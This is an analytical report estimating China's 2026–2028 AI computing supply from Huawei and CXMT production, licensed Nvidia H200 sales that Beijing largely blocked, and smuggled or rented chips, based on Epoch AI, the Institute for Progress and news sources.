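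To make HBM, CXMT has to produce DRAM dies, etch vertical holes through them for wiring, grind them thin and bond them in stacks of eight or twelve. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that about 35% of the dies work and 70% of the stacks survive assembly, so about a quarter of the dies end up in usable HBM. If each layer carries the same risk, a 70% success rate for eight-layer stacks would fall to 59% for twelve-layer stacks.

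CXMT's newer version, HBM3E, has similar problems. According to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 20% to 30% of it meets specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In testing, it performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. In October 2026, CXMT nevertheless planned to begin limited production within two months because Chinese chip designers were so short of memory.

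CXMT has a financial reason to expand HBM production slowly. Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that the company's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026, and a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. At the end of 2025, CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect it to use 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. These forecasts assume the government will push CXMT to make more HBM than it would for profit alone.

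The only other Chinese supplier in Epoch AI's estimates is XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan, which Epoch expects to make a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. That estimate may be too high. XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, found no confirmed production in November.

The HBM shortage has raised AI chip prices. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a card with its Ascend 950DT, up 20% to 50% in two months, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which has twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth and more than four times its arithmetic speed. HBM that reaches China through unofficial channels costs several times the normal price.

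Packaging, which joins the logic dies and memory, is less of an obstacle. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for decades, and export controls cover few of the bonding machines they need. But a failed package can waste working dies and scarce HBM, and Epoch assumes in its model that one package in five fails.

### Epoch's count for 2026

Because memory is so scarce, Epoch AI calculates how many chips each of Huawei's available sources of memory can support. Multiplying the number of chips by their rated speeds gives the computing power in the last column.

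| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The 950PR figure is Huawei's reported production target. Epoch believes this chip uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper memory common in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. In a photograph that appears to show the chip, the memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

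The 910C figure depends on how much of the foreign HBM stockpile remained. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, and that China had about 13 million in all. Epoch assumes 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910B takes four stacks and a 910C takes eight. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million stacks, including those lost in failed packages. After similar losses, the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 working 910Cs. Epoch adds 150,000 because some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory instead of the stockpile.

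The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the model. Epoch treated unusual increases in the revenue of two Samsung distributors as sales of smuggled HBM, then divided that revenue by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. If Chinese buyers pay several times the normal price, the same revenue represents much less memory.

Nvidia is expected to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, 3.9 times as many as Huawei. The average Nvidia chip has the computing power of 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei chip 0.59, so each Nvidia chip is about 6.6 times as powerful. Nvidia's total output would therefore have about 26 times the computing power of Huawei's (3.9 × 6.6), which Epoch rounds to 25.

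Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce, according to Epoch. If so, Huawei's 880,000 H100e would put the national total at about 1.1 million.

### When the stockpile runs out

Epoch expects Huawei to use the last of its stockpiled HBM in 2026. The 910Cs that depend on it provide almost 40% of Huawei's computing power that year, and Chinese HBM production would have to grow quickly just to make up for their loss.

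Epoch has not published a separate production figure for 2027, but its assumptions allow a rough estimate. It assumes that an AI chip is finished five months after its memory wafer is started, so the HBM in chips finished in 2027 comes from wafers that CXMT starts between August 2026 and July 2027. If CXMT expands steadily between the year-end levels that Wang and colleagues forecast, it will start about 385,000 HBM wafers in that period, compared with about 105,000 for the chips finished in 2026. Epoch also expects Huawei's share of CXMT's output to fall from 75% to 70% as other chip designers compete for supply.

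Chinese HBM would then support about 410,000 H100e of Huawei chips in 2027, 3.4 times as much as in 2026. If Huawei also makes another 750,000 Ascend 950PRs and smuggles as much HBM as before, its total will be about 830,000 H100e, slightly less than in 2026. Better yields at CXMT would raise the total. If Huawei stopped making the 950PR, which uses slower memory, the total would fall to about 450,000 H100e.

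A newer chip will not necessarily increase China's total computing power. In September 2026, Huawei moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, The Straits Times reported in *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei says each generation roughly doubles the computing power of the last. But if a 960 also needs twice as much memory, a fixed supply of HBM will be enough for only half as many chips, and their total computing power will be the same.

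Epoch estimates that in 2028 Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM alone, about 1% of Nvidia's output. The gap in 2026 is nearly 200-fold, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 the memory gap would shrink to 11-fold, but Nvidia would get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, leaving an overall gap of about 100-fold.

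Huawei compares better with Nvidia when Epoch measures memory bandwidth, which matters most for inference, instead of arithmetic. By that measure, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

### How other forecasts compare

McGuire made two projections in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute. His median case followed the high end of published estimates, and his high case was twice that. The table converts his figures and those of Patel and colleagues to H100 equivalents, counting a 910C as 0.76 H100s and a 950 as 0.51.

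| Forecast for Huawei | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 chips (about 0.2 million H100e) | none |
| McGuire, median | 1 million chips (0.6 million H100e) | 2 million chips (1 million H100e) |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million chips (0.9 million H100e) | about 0.8 million H100e, calculated from its assumptions |
| McGuire, high | 2 million chips (1.3 million H100e) | 4 million chips (2 million H100e) |

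Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei could not make a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch's later figure is much higher, but its estimate of how many chips Chinese HBM can support is similar, at 240,000 compared with their 250,000 to 300,000. The difference in the totals comes from foreign memory and the 950PR. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. They also considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei later designed the 950PR, a high-volume chip that Epoch thinks uses it.

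McGuire projects numbers of chips without calculating the memory they would need. His high case for 2025, 800,000 chips, matches Epoch's later estimate and is close to the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025, so his high case for 2027 is worth taking seriously. The 2027 high case is the only one in which Huawei adds 2 million H100e in a single year. SMIC might be able to make enough chips for this, since 4 million Ascend 950s would take about 16,500 wafers a month at the yields above. But if all of them used HBM, they would need about five times as much as Chinese factories are likely to supply to Huawei. The high case is therefore plausible only if most of the chips use slower memory or Huawei finds a large new foreign source of HBM.

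The Institute for Progress forecasts that China's total supply of AI chips, including foreign ones, will grow from 4.6 million H100e in October 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. That increase is several times what Chinese factories seem able to add in a year, so most of it would have to come from foreign chips unless the institute expects much higher domestic output.

Official and company targets have been more optimistic. Chinese chipmakers wanted to triple the country's AI chip output in 2026, according to a Financial Times report in The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. By Epoch's figures, Huawei's own output will not quite double, rising from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million.

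Cambricon, probably the most important of Huawei's Chinese rivals, aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that about four in five of its dies fail to meet specifications, and it competes with Huawei for wafers at SMIC. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, is supplying 100,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026. Alibaba has many in-house chips, but each is equivalent to only about 0.15 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's figures. These companies add much more to China's chip count than to its computing power. They need the same scarce wafers and memory as Huawei, so if they grow faster than expected in 2027, some of that growth will come at Huawei's expense.

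### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. In a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwells, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others regardless of what the rest are doing. Between racks, the speed falls to about 100 gigabytes a second. Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects chips at a lower speed, 400 gigabytes a second, but maintains it across 384 chips. Huawei's 8,192-chip system has 64 chips in each rack, 16 racks in each group and eight groups. Each chip can put about 1,000 gigabytes a second into the network, but messages to a distant group may travel more slowly.

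This arrangement could suit some of the largest AI models. A mixture-of-experts model consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Huawei can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip stores and runs fewer of them. The chips must then exchange huge numbers of messages, but most are tiny, so how much data each link can carry per second matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive each message.

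Larger systems also use more electricity. CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware. More importantly, connecting chips only helps developers use more of their rated computing power. It doesn't increase the number of chips available. An 8,192-chip system of Ascend 950s is equivalent to about 4,100 H100s, and all the 950s that Epoch expects in 2026 would fill about 130 such systems. Huawei said in September that its largest clusters could support a million processors, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. Building one that size would take almost a full year's production of the 950.

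Software affects how much work customers get from these systems. In an example from Epoch, one Nvidia rack produced about 1,900 tokens (fragments of text) per second from each chip with one inference program and about 9,200 with another. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that Huawei's programming system, CANN, had more than 4 million developers, but Huawei's chairman said in September that 5,270 developers were active each month.

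CANN is improving with use. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips before releasing it in April 2026, and Alibaba and Tencent offered the model to their cloud customers within hours. Huawei also designed the Ascend 950 to support a programming style used in Nvidia's CUDA, which should make existing software easier to adapt. Epoch thinks Chinese developers could help Huawei find and fix weaknesses in CANN, much as American laboratories have done for Nvidia. So far the progress is mainly in inference. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia chips for training.

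### What could prove the forecast wrong

CXMT could improve faster than analysts expect. Raising its HBM yield from 25% to 50% would double its HBM output from the same number of wafers. It could also convert more of its ordinary DRAM production to HBM, since Wang and colleagues expect it to have capacity for about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2026. Alibaba and Cambricon have been testing its HBM3E and could put it in products in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. But improvements after July 2027 would come too late for that year's AI chips, so unexpectedly fast progress is more likely to raise chip output in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, Epoch estimates that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e.

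Expansion also depends on foreign machines, and the controls on them have gaps. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American restrictions only after six months, or not at all, which gave Chinese companies time to stock up. The Dutch company ASML could still sell China deep-ultraviolet machines that could make 7-nanometre chips, and CXMT could buy equipment for etching the vertical holes in HBM from Japanese suppliers. Epoch's 2026 equipment survey still lists this etching step as only partly controlled, because the rules cover the American supplier Lam Research but not Japan's Tokyo Electron.

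Huawei has used such openings to build up its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. According to Patel and colleagues, some reports suggested that factories under Huawei's control could produce more than SMIC by the end of 2026. If they do, China will have many more logic dies, but it will still need memory for them. Huawei also plans to fit more transistors into a chip by stacking logic dies, but this will not affect its Ascend chips until 2030.

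Smuggling more HBM would increase chip production sooner. Wang and colleagues describe companies in third countries attaching HBM to partly assembled products that exporters can legally ship to China, where buyers remove the memory and put it on Chinese chips. Epoch calculated that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, its output would rise to 11 million H100e, still only 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

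Huawei could also make more chips that do not need HBM, such as the 950PR. Inference has two stages. The chip first processes the whole request, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which requires fast memory. The 950PR is designed for the first stage, so a data centre can use it there and save its HBM chips for the second. Making another 750,000 of the 950PR would add 380,000 H100e and take only about 3,100 wafers a month at the yields above. This is probably the easiest way for Huawei to exceed the forecast for 2027, although the extra chips would be of limited use for training.

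There is also some doubt about what memory the 950PR contains. Huawei calls it HBM of its own design and has not said who makes it. Epoch thinks it is closer to phone memory, which is consistent with its bandwidth being only half that of the older 910C. Also, no Chinese company is known to produce HBM in volume. If Huawei's description is right and the memory is Chinese, the country's HBM output is already four to five times what Epoch estimates, and the projections for 2027 and 2028 are much too low. Taking the chip apart, as Ahmad and Wagner did with Huawei's phone processor, would help settle this.

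## How many chips can China buy legally from American companies?

By May 2026, the United States had licensed American companies to sell almost 880,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, enough to match the total computing power of the chips Huawei was expected to make that year. Nvidia seems to have sold only about 90,000 to 130,000 chips under these licences by late October, mainly because the Chinese government would not let large numbers into the country. In November, Nvidia stopped shipping them.

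### Chips made to fit the rules

After the first US controls, Nvidia sold China two scaled-down chips that met the limits, the H800 and the A800. The A800 was based on the A100, Nvidia's best chip before the H100. When the 2023 rule barred both, Nvidia switched to the much weaker H20.

Nvidia's revenue from China rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, but China's share of the company's total revenue fell from 26% to 13%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20 chips in 2024, or 150,000 H100-equivalents (H100e).

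Both governments then changed their policies on the H20. In April 2025, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export it to China, along with the MI308, a similar chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *U.S. imposes new export restrictions on AMD, Nvidia AI chips to China* (2025). In July, the US government lifted the ban. According to Ferreira's *TSMC Secures 300,000 H20 AI Chip Order As NVIDIA Boosts Supply*, Nvidia already had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock and ordered another 300,000 from TSMC. In August, the White House announced that it would take 15% of the revenue from sales of these chips to China.

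John Moolenaar, the Republican head of a House panel on China, objected that the H20 was far better than any chip China could produce in large numbers. He wanted the export limit to stay just ahead of what Chinese factories could make, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. The administration instead judged chips by how far they lagged behind the best American chips.

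By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. In September, China's internet regulator ordered firms including ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel orders for another reduced-performance chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. Nvidia's H20 sales fell to about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, or about 4,300 chips at $11,500 each.

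### From the B30A to the H200

Nvidia also hoped to sell China a newer chip, the B30A, which would be half of a B300, with one logic die and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for about half the price. President Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% less performance. But he did not discuss Blackwell with President Xi Jinping when they met in South Korea on 30 October, according to Evertiq's *Trump-Xi meeting leaves Nvidia Blackwell chips off the table* (2025). A few days later, Trump said only American customers should have the most advanced chips.

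On 8 December, Trump instead approved the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20. The H200 was still useful for advanced work, though it was no longer Nvidia's best chip. According to the Institute for Progress, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented chip clusters mainly used chips from the H200's generation at the time.

The Commerce Department set the terms in January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Officials had previously refused licences for such chips by default. They would now consider each application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips if it met several conditions, which Financial Express (2026) lists:

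- The exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer had to have compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security.

The testing also let the government collect a 25% import duty, because Nvidia had to bring the chips from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, into the United States before sending them on to China.

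### How much unlimited sales could have changed

The Institute for Progress, which opposed both sales, estimated how they would affect the computing power each country gained in 2026. Its first paper, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), projected that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s that year and Chinese companies 167,000. The institute assumed that customers in the United States would get three quarters of the American chips that did not go to China. Without exports or smuggling to China, US customers would therefore gain about 5.2 million B300 equivalents, 31 times as many as China.

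If China instead bought B30As equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned output, it would gain another 1.1 million B300 equivalents, and the American advantage would fall to 4.0 times. The institute chose 26% because that was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. It also considered a case in which China stockpiled chips and bought 45%. Chinese companies stockpiled chipmaking machines in 2024, when several foreign suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China.

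| China's purchases in 2026 | US advantage if chipmakers can expand output | US advantage if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None, but China smuggles 4% of American chips | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 45% of all American companies' planned output | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

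If chipmakers cannot expand, every chip sold to China means one fewer for customers in the United States and allied countries. The last row is extreme because Google and Amazon usually rent out their own chips instead of selling them.

The institute adapted the same model to the H200. It assumed that China would spend as much on H200s as it would on B30As but get only 70% as much computing power, because a training cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. It also included as much as $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and some smuggled Blackwells. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce the American advantage, measured by 8-bit speed, from 21 times to between 4.0 and 1.3 times.

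Measured by 4-bit speed, the advantage would fall from 49 times to between 6.7 and 2.1 times. This measure favours Blackwells because H200s and Huawei's chips cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers. The institute's summary gives the full range as 6.7 to 1.2 times, slightly wider than the figures in its main text. The institute expected the true advantage to lie between the 8-bit and 4-bit results.

These scenarios involved far more chips than the United States went on to license. Even in the lowest H200 scenario, China would buy nearly 2 million chips. On the 8-bit measure, the institute's figure of a 21-fold US advantage means about 13 million H100e for the United States and 620,000 for China. Adding 880,000 H200s to China's total cuts the advantage to between eight and nine times, still well above the range for unlimited sales.

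### From licences to deliveries

In May 2026, Reuters reported that the US had allowed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). That implies a maximum of about 750,000 chips.

Commerce Department records that a House committee released in November give a higher total. By 11 May, the department had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies wanted to sell to Chinese-linked buyers, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for all 150,000 chips they had sought. Alibaba received approval for only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it had sought, according to Business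 Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants despite Pentagon*.

The computing power of 750,000 H200s would equal about 85% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and the higher licensed total would match Huawei's output almost exactly. Chinese companies as a whole will probably make 1.1 million H100e this year. The licensed chips could have nearly doubled China's new supply, to about 2 million H100e before counting smuggled or rented chips. At least in 2026, they would have added to Chinese production rather than replaced it, because Huawei's output was limited by a memory shortage rather than by demand.

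Few of the chips arrived. Buyers had received none by mid-May, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very small. That month, The Information reported that Beijing would let companies buy limited quantities, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong without approval to enter mainland China, two people told Reuters, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

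As a rough check, Nvidia's accounts show that it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At the $27,000 price given in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, that would buy about 89,000 H200s. Such sales in the previous quarter were less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which adds at most another 40,000. The number of H200s could be lower, since Nvidia did not say how much of the $2.4 billion came from other Hopper chips.

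The chips in Hong Kong are harder to explain. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost about $16 billion, several times what Nvidia reported in sales to China. Many may be unsold stock, since Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in its warehouses in December 2025. Reuters' sources may also have overstated the number.

On 17 November, Nvidia's Colette Kress said the company was "no longer shipping" Hopper chips to China, even though Washington had licensed the sales, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason. The Commerce Department had just restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.

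Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, and in early December he again argued in Congress for selling to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

### Why Beijing turned the chips away

Beijing wanted Chinese companies to keep buying Chinese chips. In December 2025, officials considered making companies buy a set proportion of domestic chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Under the limited approvals reported in July, companies could use H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but were to give priority to domestic chips for inference. This protected a market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, whose chips could already handle inference.

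The Chinese government also cited national security when it warned state-linked companies against buying Nvidia products, according to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*. One fear is that American chips could contain hidden weaknesses that the United States might exploit. The January rule probably did little to ease that fear, since every H200 had to pass through an American laboratory before reaching China. Congress is also close to requiring a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sold abroad.

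Chinese companies also had reason to doubt that supply would last. The US government had blocked the H20 and then allowed it again within about three months, and it could just as easily stop licensing the H200. A developer that built its software and data centres around Nvidia chips might then be unable to buy more. Nvidia's halt in November showed that supply could stop even while the US government allowed sales.

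In October 2025, the Institute for Progress suggested that Beijing might also be rejecting weak chips to persuade Washington to offer the B30A. It expected any restrictions to be short-lived or limited, because Chinese factories could not meet demand. It was right about the shortage. By the end of October 2026, unofficial sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. But Beijing kept most of the H200s out, so the institute seems to have underestimated how severe a shortage the government would accept.

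In 2026, Beijing's limit on H200-class chips was tighter than Washington's. Washington licensed about a quarter of the chips that companies applied to sell, and Nvidia's sales to China came to between a tenth and a seventh of the licensed number. This is a problem for Amodei's claim that only well-enforced US export controls could stop China from getting millions of chips. US controls still mattered a great deal, because they kept out the more powerful Blackwells and limited how many H200s Beijing could have accepted. But Beijing could relax its own limit much faster than Chinese factories could expand.

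### What China can still buy

The chips in Hong Kong are the largest legal supply that could reach mainland China quickly. If all 600,000 entered the mainland, they would raise China's total computing power by about 10% to 15%. Moving them there would require Beijing's permission and probably a change in Nvidia's policy. The US government has kept its H200 rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions.

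Chinese companies have turned to the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia can still sell them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million, and total Chinese orders exceed 6 million, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia has told its partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they requested, with deliveries starting in early 2027.

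To stay below the licence threshold, the card can presumably have at most about 30% of an H100's processing performance. Deliveries of 300,000 to 600,000 cards would add at most 90,000 to 180,000 H100e. Nvidia did not design the card to work in large clusters, and buyers mainly want it for inference. At $11,400 per card, buyers would pay at least $37,000 for the processing performance of one H100, more than the price of an H200. In 2025, the same companies showed little interest in a similar card, partly because they hoped Washington would soon allow better ones.

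Sales of Blackwell chips to China are unlikely to become legal in time to affect 2027. In an interview during his November 2026 visit to China, Trump said he would allow them in "two years or three years", once Nvidia had something better, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. His term ends in January 2029, so a later president might have to make that decision. Congressional leaders have also agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so if it becomes law this winter, the ban will last until at least mid-2028. By then Blackwells will be about three years old, and developers have typically trained their leading models on a generation of chips for about four years.

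## How many chips can Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought AI chips equal to about 660,000 H100s into China, although the figure could be less than half or more than twice that. Chinese companies also rent chips equal to about 1.2 million H100s in other countries, mainly in South-East Asia. American officials mostly tolerated the renting until November 2026, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences for it. The rule will probably stop rented capacity from growing quickly, but it may not remove much of what Chinese companies already rent.

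### How smugglers get chips into China

In most known cases, a front company outside China buys servers containing Nvidia chips, supposedly for its own use, and takes delivery in a country where the sale is legal. Brokers then move the servers to China and resell them. Selling such chips is legal within China, so dealers there can advertise openly. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), their prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. Buyers also get no support from Nvidia, and ChinaTalk was unsure how much of the smuggled computing power is usable in large clusters.

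The largest criminal case concerns the server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors have charged several of its employees with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a buyer called Company-1 in the indictment. They allege that Company-1 had nowhere to put so many servers and that most of them went on to China through brokers. In the indictment, however, they explicitly place only $510 million worth of servers in China, all from April and May 2025. Epoch therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China.

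The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is weaker. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch considers it possible that none did. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

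The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. But a Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

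The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned over reports about his relationship with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang. The Information reported that their ties had contributed to at least $7.5 billion in chip sales to China. Reuters could not verify reports that she had helped arrange smuggling.

Internal Megaspeed records obtained by Reuters list $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. The records contain no evidence that hardware reached China. Some of the largest contracts were with Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, for computing power in overseas data centres. One order was for 440 Blackwell systems at $1.52 billion, or about $3.5 million each. At that price, each system is probably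 a rack of 72 chips, so the order would total about 32,000 chips, or 79,000 H100e.

Megaspeed may therefore have been mainly a rental business. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November because of the risk that they would divert chips. Alibaba denies having diverted any.

### Estimating the smuggling that nobody detected

Epoch AI made two estimates of the total, one from chips that left the legal supply chain and one from chips on sale in China.

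The first starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two unproven cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up 89% of that computing power. A much smaller share is backed by admissions, such as the plea deal over 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case.

Epoch reduces the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then divides the result by its estimate of the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected. Nobody knows the true share. Epoch's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, a footnote gives 10% to 60%, and both put the middle value at about 25%. Epoch bases its estimate on research into other hidden crimes, in which investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud.

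The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. At a 25% detection rate, that median implies that about 130,000 H100e from the known cases reached China. The table keeps the 130,000 fixed and changes only the detection rate.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled by the end of 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 50% | 265,000 |
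| 80% | 165,000 |

Using one detection rate for every case is questionable, because large orders are harder to hide than small ones. For example, a broker's $120 million order of 2,400 chips was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. If investigators have already found most of the big schemes, multiplying the figures for Supermicro and Megaspeed by four gives too high a total. But some big investigations may still be secret, since the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before prosecutors made that case public.

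Epoch's other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times found 70 to 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 for that year, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The middle of those ranges, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 dealers selling roughly 1,600 chips each, or about 118,000 chips. Epoch also assumes about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which brings the total for 2024 to about 144,000.

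For 2025, Epoch allows for much larger sales between April and July, when the United States had blocked the H20. The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in those months, nearly $400 million of it through a single company. With 2025 included, the dealer method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch combined this with the estimate from known cases, which it gave more weight, and got 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

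### How the estimates compare

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. They estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk started from their figure to make its own estimate for 2025.

| Median estimate | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
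|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Total by the end of 2025, in H100e | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch's total is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's in computing power, mostly because it assumes smugglers moved newer chips. Epoch thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of H100s. The evidence favours Epoch's assumption. The Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the one buyers most wanted and could most easily get, and the Supermicro indictment also describes B200s going to China.

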